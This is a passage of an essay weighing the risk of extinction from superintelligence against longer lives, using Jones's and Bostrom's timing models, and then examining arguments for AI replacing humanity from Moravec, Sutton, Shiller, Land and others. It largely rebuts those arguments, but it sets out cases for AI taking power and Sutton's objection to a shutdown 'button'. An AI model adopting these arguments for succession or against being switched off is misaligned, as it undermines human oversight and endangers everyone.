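AI has already helped produce new drugs. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had given the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, which the company discovered and designed with AI. Phase 3 is normally the last stage of testing before a company applies for approval. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills people within two to four years of diagnosis.

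The earlier results are encouraging but slight. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the trial had 71 patients, of whom 18 took 60 mg of rentosertib once a day and 17 took a placebo. After 12 weeks, the patients on that dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than before. Those on the placebo had lost 20.3 millilitres, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the drug makes anyone live longer.

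AI saves Insilico time in finding a candidate drug, but not in the steps that follow. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI can get the company from nothing to a candidate drug in 9 to 18 months, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic". *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company identified the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, at the end of 2019. The new trial will follow 320 patients for a year each, and Insilico hopes for approval in September 2030, which would be almost 11 years after it identified the target. Zhavoronkov suspects that TNIK also plays a part in ageing, but says proving it will take more experiments.

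Amodei anticipated this problem. He argues that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID within months because the vaccines worked so well. This argument is good for a drug that cures a fatal disease, but weaker for one that slows ageing, since researchers might have to wait decades to see whether people lived longer. Amodei hopes for biomarkers, such as blood tests, that reliably measure how fast someone is ageing, but he concedes that scientists might double the human lifespan and not know it for some time. People deciding whether to accept the risk of superintelligence in return for longer lives would therefore have to rely on a forecast.

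### How a longer life changes the sum

Suppose people must choose between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. A launch either kills everyone or succeeds. Let V₀ be the value of existing people's remaining lives without AI, V₁ their value if the launch succeeds, and F the value of all future generations. If the probability of extinction is p, launching is worth (1 − p)(V₁ + F) on average, and never launching is worth V₀ + F. The two are equal when:

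highest acceptable p = (V₁ − V₀) / (V₁ + F)

As an example, take an average person who has 40 years left without AI and would have 200 with it. People often care less about benefits the further off they are, so suppose each year counts for about 2% less than the one before. With continuous discounting, T years are then worth (1 − e^(−0.02T)) / 0.02. That makes V₀ about 27.5 and V₁ about 49.1. The acceptable risk now depends on F, measured in years per person alive today:

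| Value of future generations (F) | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002% |

Someone who cares only about people alive today should accept a 40% risk of extinction, while someone who sets F at 1,000 should refuse a 3% risk, even if the two agree about every fact of medicine and AI. An F of 1,000 is not extreme, since it is roughly what we get by counting the lives of a population of today's size over the next thousand years, without discounting them.

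The calculation also assumes that AI will deliver the extra years if it doesn't kill everyone. If there is only a 50% chance of that, the acceptable risk falls from 44% to 28%. Another assumption is that waiting carries no risk, though a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity even without superintelligence. If there were a 5% chance of such a disaster soon, and a successful launch would prevent it, the acceptable risk from AI with F at 1,000 would rise from 2% to about 7%.

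### Jones on wealth and survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) calculates how much risk people should accept for faster economic growth, and then adds longer life to the calculation. In his first model, AI makes people 10% richer for every year they use it, but each year carries some risk of extinction. He estimates from what Americans will pay to avoid dangers that a year of life is worth about six times what a person spends in a year. In the model, people should use the AI until that ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. If the risk is 1%, they should stop when the ratio reaches 10. If it is 2%, the limit is 5, so they should not use the AI at all because the ratio is already about 6.

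Life becomes more valuable relative to money as people get richer, but how quickly depends on how fast the benefit of extra money declines, which economists represent with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, people should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. Jones says he made up the yearly risks, so these results illustrate how the choice works but are weak evidence about AI itself.

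In Jones's second model, people face the risk once, when they adopt AI. Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, and AI may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. He also considers a case where AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite wealth, same death rate | Infinite wealth, half the death rate |
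|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer life does far more than money to justify the risk. Even infinite wealth adds little, because well-being has a ceiling and people with average American incomes are already fairly close to it. Extra years of life don't lose their value in this way. In Jones's model, the value of the future shrinks by 2% a year without AI, and deaths account for half of that. If AI halves the death rate, the value shrinks by 1.5% a year instead, which makes the whole future worth a third more. That gain alone would justify a 25% risk.

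Giving more weight to the future can justify even greater risks in Jones's model. He imagines a world where the same number of people are born every year. If AI permanently doubled everyone's lifespan, twice as many people would be alive at any time, so someone who wanted the largest total of well-being would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. This result differs from the earlier example with F because AI doubles F here, while the earlier formula kept F the same with or without AI.

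That makes sense if the choice is between AI now and no AI ever. If people could build it later and more safely, future generations would live longer anyway, and hurrying would do very little for them. Jones acknowledges that he left out delay and safety research. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses, and in 2025 corrected an error in the code that had hidden some cases where a pause was best.

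### Bostrom on when to operate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued on both sides of this question. In 2003 he counted the interests of future people and concluded that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only the interests of people alive today. It compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a player who declines is safe, whereas people who decline superintelligence will still die, as about 170,000 do every day.

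Bostrom assumes people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, so the average person would live another 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. This result comes from the earlier formula with F set to zero and no discounting. If AI added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the limit would be 33%.

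The 97% figure depends on treating 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. His later models give less weight to years added to an already long life.

He then considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. For example, if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a 20% risk falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. The table gives the waiting times he finds best, without discounting.

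| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These numbers follow from a simple rule. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch, m₁ the risk after a successful one, and k the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. People should launch once the risk of extinction has fallen to:

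(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Under Bostrom's model, people should stop waiting when another year would reduce the danger by less than their chance of dying before the launch. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, that means waiting only until the chance that the launch kills everyone falls to about 19%.

Bostrom's model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It gives everyone the same yearly risk of death, 1 in 40, because that produces an average of 40 more years of life. But most people die late in life, and 170,000 deaths a day come to about 0.8% of the population a year, not 2.5%. With realistic death rates, people following the same rule would wait until the risk from AI was about 7%. If that risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth of what remained each year, they would wait roughly ten years instead of eight months.

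Discounting the future can also change the best time to launch. If the risk is 50% and nobody can reduce it, a discount rate of 3% a year changes the best choice from launching now to never launching. But if life after the launch would be twice as good as well as longer, launching now is best again.

In the more detailed models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, safety work goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because they can test the system itself. The best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also considers tests that could reveal how dangerous the system is. A good result would allow an earlier launch, and a bad one would delay it. Using such tests is better than fixing a launch date in advance,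 provided the developers would stop if the results were bad.

### Who agreed to the operation?

Surgery requires the patient's consent and risks only that patient's life, but a company that launched superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people, most of whom it hadn't asked and none of whom could refuse. Bostrom accepts that their interests differ, since people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch, while young and healthy people can wait. He argues that the launch should come sooner if society gives extra weight to whoever is worst off.

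Someone in favour of launching could reply that the people who die during a delay haven't consented to that either. This is true, and a rule that required everyone's agreement would forbid both a launch and a ban. But a society that waits can still decide to launch later, while extinction can't be undone. Most people also think it is worse to impose a new danger on someone than to leave them with one they already face. A vote could resolve some of the disagreement, though children, who have the most years to lose, couldn't take part.

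We also can't use the number of years people have left to predict what they would choose. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he probably has well under 40 years left, but he is more worried that AI will kill him before he is 65.

The risk that suits the people making the decision may also be too high for everyone else. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that humanity could reasonably accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept more. If safety research then reduces the risk from 60% to 30%, a selfish developer who would have refused to deploy AGI at 60% may deploy it at 30%, which would put humanity in more danger than before.

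### Do future people count?

Bostrom's paper deliberately leaves out future people, and he doesn't claim that this approach covers all of ethics. The case for leaving them out is that a person who never exists isn't deprived of anything. But suppose a pill gave everyone alive 200 healthy years and made them all sterile. If only existing people matter, and they didn't mind being childless, they should all take it, even though humanity would then die out. Many people would consider that a terrible loss, which gives them reason to put F well above zero.

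F may be above zero even for someone who counts only existing people. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that ordinary people want things that a sum of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. A grandmother might turn down a gamble that would raise her own life expectancy because it was bad for her grandchildren. Bostrom replies in the paper that young people also want their parents and grandparents to live. These concerns may balance out within families, but hardly anyone has an opposing wish for the world to end sooner for their parents' sake.

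### Would a delay forfeit the benefit or postpone it?

A delay would deprive some people of the benefit and make others wait for it. At today's death rate, about 8% of the people now alive, or over 600 million, would die during a ten-year delay. The rest would still be alive when the safer system arrived, and later generations would have it too. Even someone who counts only existing people could choose the delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about eight percentage points.

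Better medicine would also mean fewer deaths during a pause. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, which starts with a 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. If the death rate fell to that of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years with a lower discount rate. Treatments such as rentosertib, which researchers developed without superintelligence, could therefore weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom doubts that weaker AI will lower death rates quickly, because new drugs must go through trials. Trials might also slow the benefits of a superintelligence, though probably by less if its drugs worked much better.

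The strongest argument against a delay is that it might never end. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban or push the work into secret military projects. Suppose a pause would halve the risk of extinction from 20% to 10% but had a 15% chance of becoming permanent. The chance of a successful launch would then be 76.5% with the pause and 80% without it, so people who care only about living for centuries should reject the pause. People who care mainly about humanity's survival should accept it, because they would lose much less from a permanent ban, and humanity would have a 91.5% chance of surviving with the pause, compared with 80% without it.

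## The case for welcoming human replacement

The sums about longer life treat extinction as a total loss, because if AI kills everyone, nothing of value remains. Successionists, who think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, disagree. The AI that remained could have value of its own. We can add this to the earlier formula by letting S stand for the value of an AI civilisation without humans. Launching a superintelligence is then worth:

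(1 − p)(V₁ + F) + pS

If S is at least as large as V₀ + F, the value of present and future people without AI, and a successful launch would benefit people, then launching is the better choice however likely it is to cause extinction. Setting S at zero gives the earlier results. Successionists therefore need a reason to think S is high, and they have looked for one in evolution and in theories of what makes a mind valuable. Some also argue that trying to resist replacement would be useless.

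### Butler's joke and Moravec's children

Samuel Butler applied the theory of evolution to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, less than four years after Darwin published the theory. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. He argued that machines evolved according to their usefulness to people, much as animals evolved by natural selection. The pocket watch, for example, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and clocks might one day go extinct. Butler concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", since people were giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves every day.

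Butler thought these machine successors would feel no envy, greed or guilt, and that humans would look up to them. He expected them to treat us as kindly as we treat horses and dogs, because they would need us to build, feed and repair them. But in his last paragraph he called for "war to the death" against machines. He wrote that anyone who wished humanity well should destroy every machine at once, and that if this was impossible, people were already slaves to them.

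Butler was at least half joking. He claimed that farm animals are happier because people eat them, and he regretted that courtship between steam engines was still a long way off. Two years later, in "Lucubratio Ebria" (reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, 1914), he argued nearly the opposite, that machines are extra limbs that extend their owners. But the joke has a serious weakness, since its machines are kind only while they need us. When tractors replaced draught animals, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. Butler saw this problem himself and wrote that machines would depend on people only until the machines could reproduce.

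Hans Moravec described that moment in *Mind Children* and welcomed it. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, he wrote, culture will no longer need human biology, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He expected the human race to lose its place to "its own artificial progeny", but he denied that this would be oblivion. Much of what people value in themselves is learned, so genes do not carry it and most of it dies with them. Robots could inherit it, so Moravec thought of them as our children. He told Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that the whole human race could retire comfortably on the work of robot industry.

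Moravec's picture of machines as our children is attractive because parents are usually glad when their children outlive and outdo them. But people already have human children, who would have no future in Moravec's world. A couple who adopted a brilliant child would not normally be pleased if that child left no room for their other children.

### The argument from evolution

Some successionists see AI as the next stage of a process that led from matter to life and from life to intelligence. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly defended this view in an argument with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party in 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, recalled Page calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Nearly everything the public knows about Page's view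 comes from Tegmark and Musk, who fell out with Page over it.

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, the top prize in his field, for his work on how machines learn from rewards. In an interview that Landymore summarises, Sutton said that most species go extinct and that there is nothing sacred about ours. He thought humans were the most interesting part of the universe for now but might not always be. In an earlier interview for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

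Effective accelerationism (usually shortened to "e/acc"), a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon and others started online in 2022, bases the argument on physics. Its founders held that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use up energy faster, and saw living things and markets as examples. They wanted intelligence to spread into whatever material served it best, without favouring biology. Many people who later adopted the label only wanted faster growth and fewer regulations, so the label alone is weak evidence that someone would welcome human extinction.

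Even if AI is the next stage of evolution, that does not make it good. Evolution also produced wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive. Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, argued in 1893 that moral progress depends on resisting the "cosmic process" of evolution, as hospitals do when they save people who would otherwise die. It is also doubtful that evolution has stages. Tapeworms descend from animals that had a gut, and they lost it because they did better without one.

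Measuring progress by energy leads to odd results too. The sun uses far more energy than humanity does, and nobody thinks it is more valuable. Counting energy per kilogram doesn't solve the problem, because an old-fashioned 60-watt light bulb, which weighs about 30 grams, uses more than a hundred times as much power per kilogram as a human brain.

Butler's letter contains another objection, though he did not intend it as one. If machines survive by being useful to people, then they develop through breeding, as sheep and carnations do, and breeders can choose what to breed or stop breeding altogether.

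Successionists can reply that we are glad evolution did not stop with the apes, and that anyone who approves of every earlier replacement should explain what is wrong with the next one. But we are glad because we benefited, and our benefit gave *Homo erectus* no reason to help. Some people would give a less selfish reason, that the world now contains music, science and friendship. They may be right, but then the argument for replacement depends on the value of these things and no longer needs the appeal to evolution.

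### The argument from value

The philosopher Derek Shiller gave the most careful version of the argument from value in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017). In outline, it goes like this:

1. If people can give the future a much better world at a fairly small cost to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do it.
2. People will probably be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits they choose, including much better lives than human ones.
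3. Humans and these beings would need the same resources.
4. So people should let humanity die out and leave the resources to the artificial beings.

Humans could be replaced without anyone being killed, because people could stop having children. The argument also assumes that a mind's worth doesn't depend on what it is made of. The successionists David Price met regard silicon and biology as "merely different substrates" for consciousness, according to his Wall Street Journal essay, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

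Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, wants people to build what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly let it decide the future instead of humanity. He told the Journal, in cruder language, that creatures with opposable thumbs will not hold all moral value until the end of the universe. Few people think they will, but someone can believe that other minds might matter as much as ours, or more, and still want humans to continue to exist.

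Shiller's third premise is therefore important, but it is weaker than it looks. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so a civilisation that could collect most of the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving this planet to humans. Someone who wants to maximise total value would still object, because if a digital mind ran on 100 watts, the sunlight reaching the Earth could in principle power more than a thousand trillion of them. The case for replacing humans rather than sharing with them thus depends on the view that we ought to produce the largest possible total of value and may not set aside any resources for humans at the expense of that total.

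Not every successionist holds that view. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession: the ideology of successionism* agrees that we should distrust any mathematics that assigns the most value to a uniform cloud of gas. The commenter compares replacement to improving a forest, and would be delighted to see a far better forest somewhere but would not want it to replace every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable. The commenter's example of successionism that maximises nothing is replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's older models. That avoids the gas cloud, but a preference for Claude's character has no more authority than a preference for human beings, and valuing variety is a good reason to keep both.

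### What if nobody is there?

If the successors were not conscious, replacement would be a disaster by most successionists' own standards. Nick Bostrom imagined a rich, technologically advanced civilisation with no one in it to enjoy anything, and called it "a Disneyland without children". As with uploads, asking the machines whether they are conscious would not settle the question, because an AI trained on human writing can describe joy and grief very well whether or not it feels them.

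Suppose an AI civilisation would be worth ten times as much as a human one if it were conscious, and nothing if it were not. Someone who wants only to maximise expected value should replace humanity if they are more than 10% confident that the machines are conscious. That could mean accepting a nearly 90% chance of a universe with no conscious experience. Keeping some humans would protect against this and take very little from the machines, so doubt about consciousness is a strong reason to prefer sharing the future with AI over being replaced by it, even for people who think AI minds could be far more valuable than ours.

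A conscious successor might also have cruel or pointless aims. Butler could simply declare that his machines would be calm and free of jealousy, and Shiller's second premise similarly supposes that people can choose the traits of the beings they create. Today's developers cannot do this reliably. The AI most likely to replace humanity against its will is one whose makers have lost control of it, and Shiller's argument does not recommend replacement by such an AI. Faggella's standard does not support it either, because most possible AIs would not be worthy. People who hold the argument from value should want to solve much of the alignment problem before any replacement. They also have no reason to hurry, because humans can be replaced later but cannot be brought back from extinction.

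Some successionists object to alignment itself. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes a Vox report in which the journalist Sigal Samuel described them as people who object to holding AI back, and even to training it to share our values. Sutton compares AI to a child and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. No parent would, but a human child starts out weak and grows up among laws, police and eight billion people of similar strength, and no single child can kill them all. Parents also shape their children's values for years, and most of us think worse of those who don't bother. Developers shape an AI through training whatever they do, so if they decline to give it good values, it will still end up with some values.

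### Is it a prejudice to prefer humans?

In a December 2026 interview with Tablet magazine, which the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation, Musk recalled that Page called him a "speciesist" for saying the future must include humans and not only machine consciousness. Musk said he then asked Page which team he was on, and that the exchange was the last straw that led him to help found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

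The older charge of speciesism dates from around 1970, when the psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous by arguing that an animal's pain matters as much as the same amount of human pain. A speciesist gives less weight to someone's interests because of their species, just as a racist does because of their race. If it is wrong to treat pigs this way, it would presumably be wrong to treat conscious machines this way too. The technologist Jaron Lanier, a critic of successionism, told the Journal that some AI researchers think a "reprehensible mind virus" makes people favour humans over AI.

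The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the comparison with racism. He imagined kind and very intelligent aliens who concluded that the universe would be better without us, and he thought that a human who sided with them would have misunderstood what ethics is for. In his view, we have no standpoint outside human life from which to judge our own importance. Successionists can answer that nationalists and racists have also appealed to loyalty to their own kind, and that some of them thought it needed no further defence. This is a good answer to Williams, because if loyalty to one's own group settled moral questions, it would do so for every group, including theirs.

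But people can reject speciesism completely without accepting replacement. Singer's principle is about beings who exist and have interests. It forbids torturing a conscious machine, and Musk seems to agree. *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* (Novak, 2026) quotes him as writing that cruelty to something that "believes it is experiencing pain is not ok". But the principle does not require us to create such a machine, let alone give it our planet. A couple who decide against a sixth child are not prejudiced against that child. The charge of prejudice would have more force if conscious AIs already existed in large numbers and humans kept everything for themselves. Even then, fairness would require humans to share with the AIs, not to give them everything.

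### Who could agree to it?

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, responding to the remarks of Page and Sutton, told Jacobin that such people were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that this should be a crime. An engineer who thinks humanity has had its turn may accept his own replacement, but he has no right to accept it on behalf of anyone else.

Replacement through childlessness looks gentler, but it would need almost everyone to take part. If 99% of people stopped having children, the remaining 1% would still number about 80 million. If their population grew at about 2% a year, the rate of the late 1960s, their descendants would number eight billion in roughly 230 years. Anyone determined to complete the replacement would have to stop them by force, which would do far more harm than the "small cost" Shiller describes.

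Successionists reply that no generation asks later ones for permission. Parents do not consult their children about being born, and the people who built railways did not poll everyone who would live beside them. Successionists can add that a ban on creating AIs would be just as one-sided, because the potential AIs have no say either. The first point has some force, since we cannot avoid making choices for later generations, but those choices normally leave them able to make their own. AIs that are never created are harder to count as victims, because nobody exists to be deprived. Anyone who does count them should also count the human generations who would never exist after a replacement.

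Consent is a problem for milder proposals too. Forethought, a research organisation that favours eventually handing decisions over to AI, counts the disenfranchisement of humans among the main objections to doing so. The objection is much stronger against replacement, because people who had only handed over power could still protest.

### The argument from inevitability

In a 2025 podcast with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave four reasons to think that succession is coming whether we like it or not:

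1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

He concluded that power will pass to AI or to humans who have augmented themselves with technology. He recommends that people be proud of this rather than horrified.

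The second and third steps look stronger every year. The first is true but proves less than Sutton needs, since rivals who disagree about almost everything have still agreed on particular bans. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a human being since. But restraint with AI would be far harder, because cloning people, unlike AI, offers little money and no military advantage. The fourth step depends on how large the gap in intelligence is. Physicists do not rule over politicians, but humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, and a superintelligence might be further above us than we are above chimpanzees. It would still have to want power, or have an aim that power would serve, and that depends partly on how people build it.

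Even if all four steps are right, they don't show that succession is good. Every patient will die one day, but that does not excuse a doctor who hastens a death. Timing also matters, since replacement in 2,000 years would allow for many more human generations than replacement in ten. Butler also thought the rise of the machines was only "a question of time", but he concluded that people should fight at once.

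Successionists argue more persuasively when they appeal not to pride but to the risk that resistance could make things worse. If machines are going to be in charge, it makes sense to treat them well, because people may do better as their respected parents than as their defeated jailers. But this is advice about how to survive a loss of control, and someone who is afraid of AI could take it too. It also gives people good reason to influence what kind of machines take over, and when.

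Believing the argument can also help make it true. A government that is sure nobody can slow AI will not try to, which gives other governments one more reason to think it can't be done.

### Nick Land and a future without consolation

Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Mind Matters (2026) quotes an essay that says Land finds this prospect joyous, because he cares about an absolute, inhuman knowledge of reality and thinks the most humans can do for it is get out of the way. Moravec, by contrast, promised humans a pleasant retirement, and Faggella wants a successor we would be glad to have.

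Land saw capitalism as a kind of machine intelligence already assembling itself, with humans as its raw material. He later became known for attacking democracy and equality. Effective accelerationism takes its name from the tradition he shaped, though its founders are much more cheerful. The essay in Mind Matters criticizes other accelerationists for retreating from his conclusion and hoping instead to revive conservative human traditions.

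Land rejected the worry that a superintelligence might pursue something trivial. He argued that any mind able to rethink its goals would drop the silly ones and seek greater intelligence, because it needs intelligence for whatever else it wants. This may be true of some minds, but a mind can also want more intelligence as a means to a trivial end, just as a miser can study economics to own more coins. And even if a machine did value intelligence above everything else, we would need a further reason to do the same.

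Land's version is a useful test of the others. He makes the same forecast as Moravec and tells most of the same evolutionary story, but he promises no kindness, happiness or gratitude. If Land's future seems horrible and Moravec's does not, then Moravec's is attractive because of its promises, and neither evolution nor inevitability gives us any reason to believe them.

### What Musk's post meant

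On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading super intelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main system at startup and then has nothing more to do. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes a 2014 post in which Musk hoped humans were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence, and an April 2025 post saying it increasingly appeared that they were. The 2026 post added the word "success", and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) read it as recasting his old warning.

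Others were more alarmed. Torres (2026) collects several reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that Musk, the world's richest man, was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had torn off a mask. Dean Ball of OpenAI said Musk had claimed that people were building a successor species, though the post did not go quite that far.

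Musk may have meant his bootloader post lightly, as a wry reference to his own old post. Pearl (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* that Musk had just announced he would say "SI" instead of "AI", after President Trump ordered the change of name. The bootloader post quoted a user who pointed out that Musk had been calling it SI in 2014.

Musk was much clearer in the Tablet interview two months later. Asked whether the bootloader's role was a tragedy, he said that digital intelligence would probably exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but that humans should not step aside. He argued that nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are, so people should remain as a last safeguard. His favourite future is the one in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where superintelligent AIs protect humans and help them flourish.

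This counts heavily against Marcus's reading, although Musk had already had two months to think about the criticism. The post is still not reassuring for someone who wants humans to stay in control. The humans in Banks's novels live long and happy lives, but the machines run nearly everything, so Musk seems to want to hand control to machines. He also owns an AI company, and what its systems are like will matter more than what he meant by "success".

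### Replaced or transformed?

Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, thinks the word "successionism" is misleading because it implies that only people who want AIs separate from us to take over would accept the end of our species. Torres argues that many transhumanists would accept it too, if transformed versions of themselves took over. In Torres's view, both groups want "posthumans" to rule and disagree only about where they should come from.

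Torres divides the agenda into two steps, creating a posthuman species and then letting it replace humanity. Some people accept the first step but reject the second, a position Torres calls the "coexistence view". Torres considers this position implausible, arguing that ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would take up resources the posthumans could use better.

The warning that coexistence will not happen by itself is fair. Horses fared badly once they were no longer useful, though dogs and cats do well without being useful because people are fond of them. Earth receives only a tiny share of the sun's light, so posthumans with any goodwill could be generous while giving up very little. But we cannot infer from this that they would have goodwill, which is the question that matters.

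Torres is less fair to some people on the list, including Dario Amodei. Amodei wrote that AI might greatly lengthen lives, that there was a chance of radically changing human biology, and that uploaded minds might someday be possible but would carry risks. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say our species should die out, and infers the danger from the likely consequences. People are responsible for foreseeing the results of their plans, but predicting that a plan will end in extinction does not show that its author wants extinction.

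The two groups also differ over consent. A woman who replaces her failing organs and later parts of her brain has chosen each step, and her neighbours can refuse. If everyone made the same choice over several centuries, biological humanity would disappear without anyone being forced out, which is harder to object to than displacement. But if those who refuse can no longer earn a living or defend their rights, the choice is free only for the first few people who make it.

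### Why the idea spreads, and how far it has spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that people who build AI, or just watch it advance, find it painful to believe that it is both impressive and very dangerous. In his view, stories in which human replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable appeal to people because they relieve that pain. Researchers who accept such a story can continue their work and feel that they are on the right side of history. Kulveit expects cultural evolution to keep producing such stories, because people pass on the ones that make them feel better.

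It is a plausible account of why someone might accept the arguments too easily, but it cannot show that the arguments are wrong. One could tell a similar story about people who fear AI, who may enjoy feeling they have seen a terrible truth that others missed. The account would be more convincing with evidence that successionism is more common among people who build AI than among others who understand it equally well, but nobody seems to have checked.

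Estimates of the number of successionists conflict. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* calls the ideology "fairly widespread within Silicon Valley". Lanier told the Journal that believers are few but hold very influential positions. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed many AI researchers off the record, finds a smaller group with what she calls "successionist-lite" views. According to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, these people are indifferent to AIs running things, or even prefer it. Qureshi, introducing the same interview, writes that "a few" hope for it. Torres asserts that practically everyone alive, about 8.3 billion people, does not want AI to take over, but cites no survey.

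This is very little evidence. Landymore's article and the Slashdot page both draw on Price's essay, and the two accounts of Sun's interviews are one source. Without the duplicates, the evidence consists of the impressions of a handful of observers, most of them worried by what they heard, and a few public statements by well-known people. That is enough to show that the view exists near the top of the field, but not whether one AI researcher in a hundred holds it or one in ten.

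The number of people counted as welcoming replacement would also depend on the question. Sutton said it would be OK for humanity to go "if it was really true that we were holding the universe back". Many people might agree with that hypothetically but refuse to work towards replacement, and fewer still would work towards it without asking everyone else. A survey whose only question was whether replacement could ever be acceptable would group them all with Nick Land.

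## The case against accepting human obsolescence

Some pessimists agree with Moravec that machines are making people obsolete but conclude that people should resist. Their claims are easy to misread because they combine predictions, value judgements and warnings. A prediction that machines will replace people is wrong if they never do, but a judgement that replacement would be bad can be right whether or not it happens. People who warn of replacement hope that others will act to prevent it.

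### Anders and the shame of being born

The German philosopher Günther Anders published his main work in 1956, but Christopher John Müller's English translation, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, did not appear until 2025. Anders had fled the Nazis and spent 14 years in the United States. Political Theology Network's *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders* connects one of his central ideas to his work on an assembly line there, where a worker who couldn't keep up with the machine felt useless.

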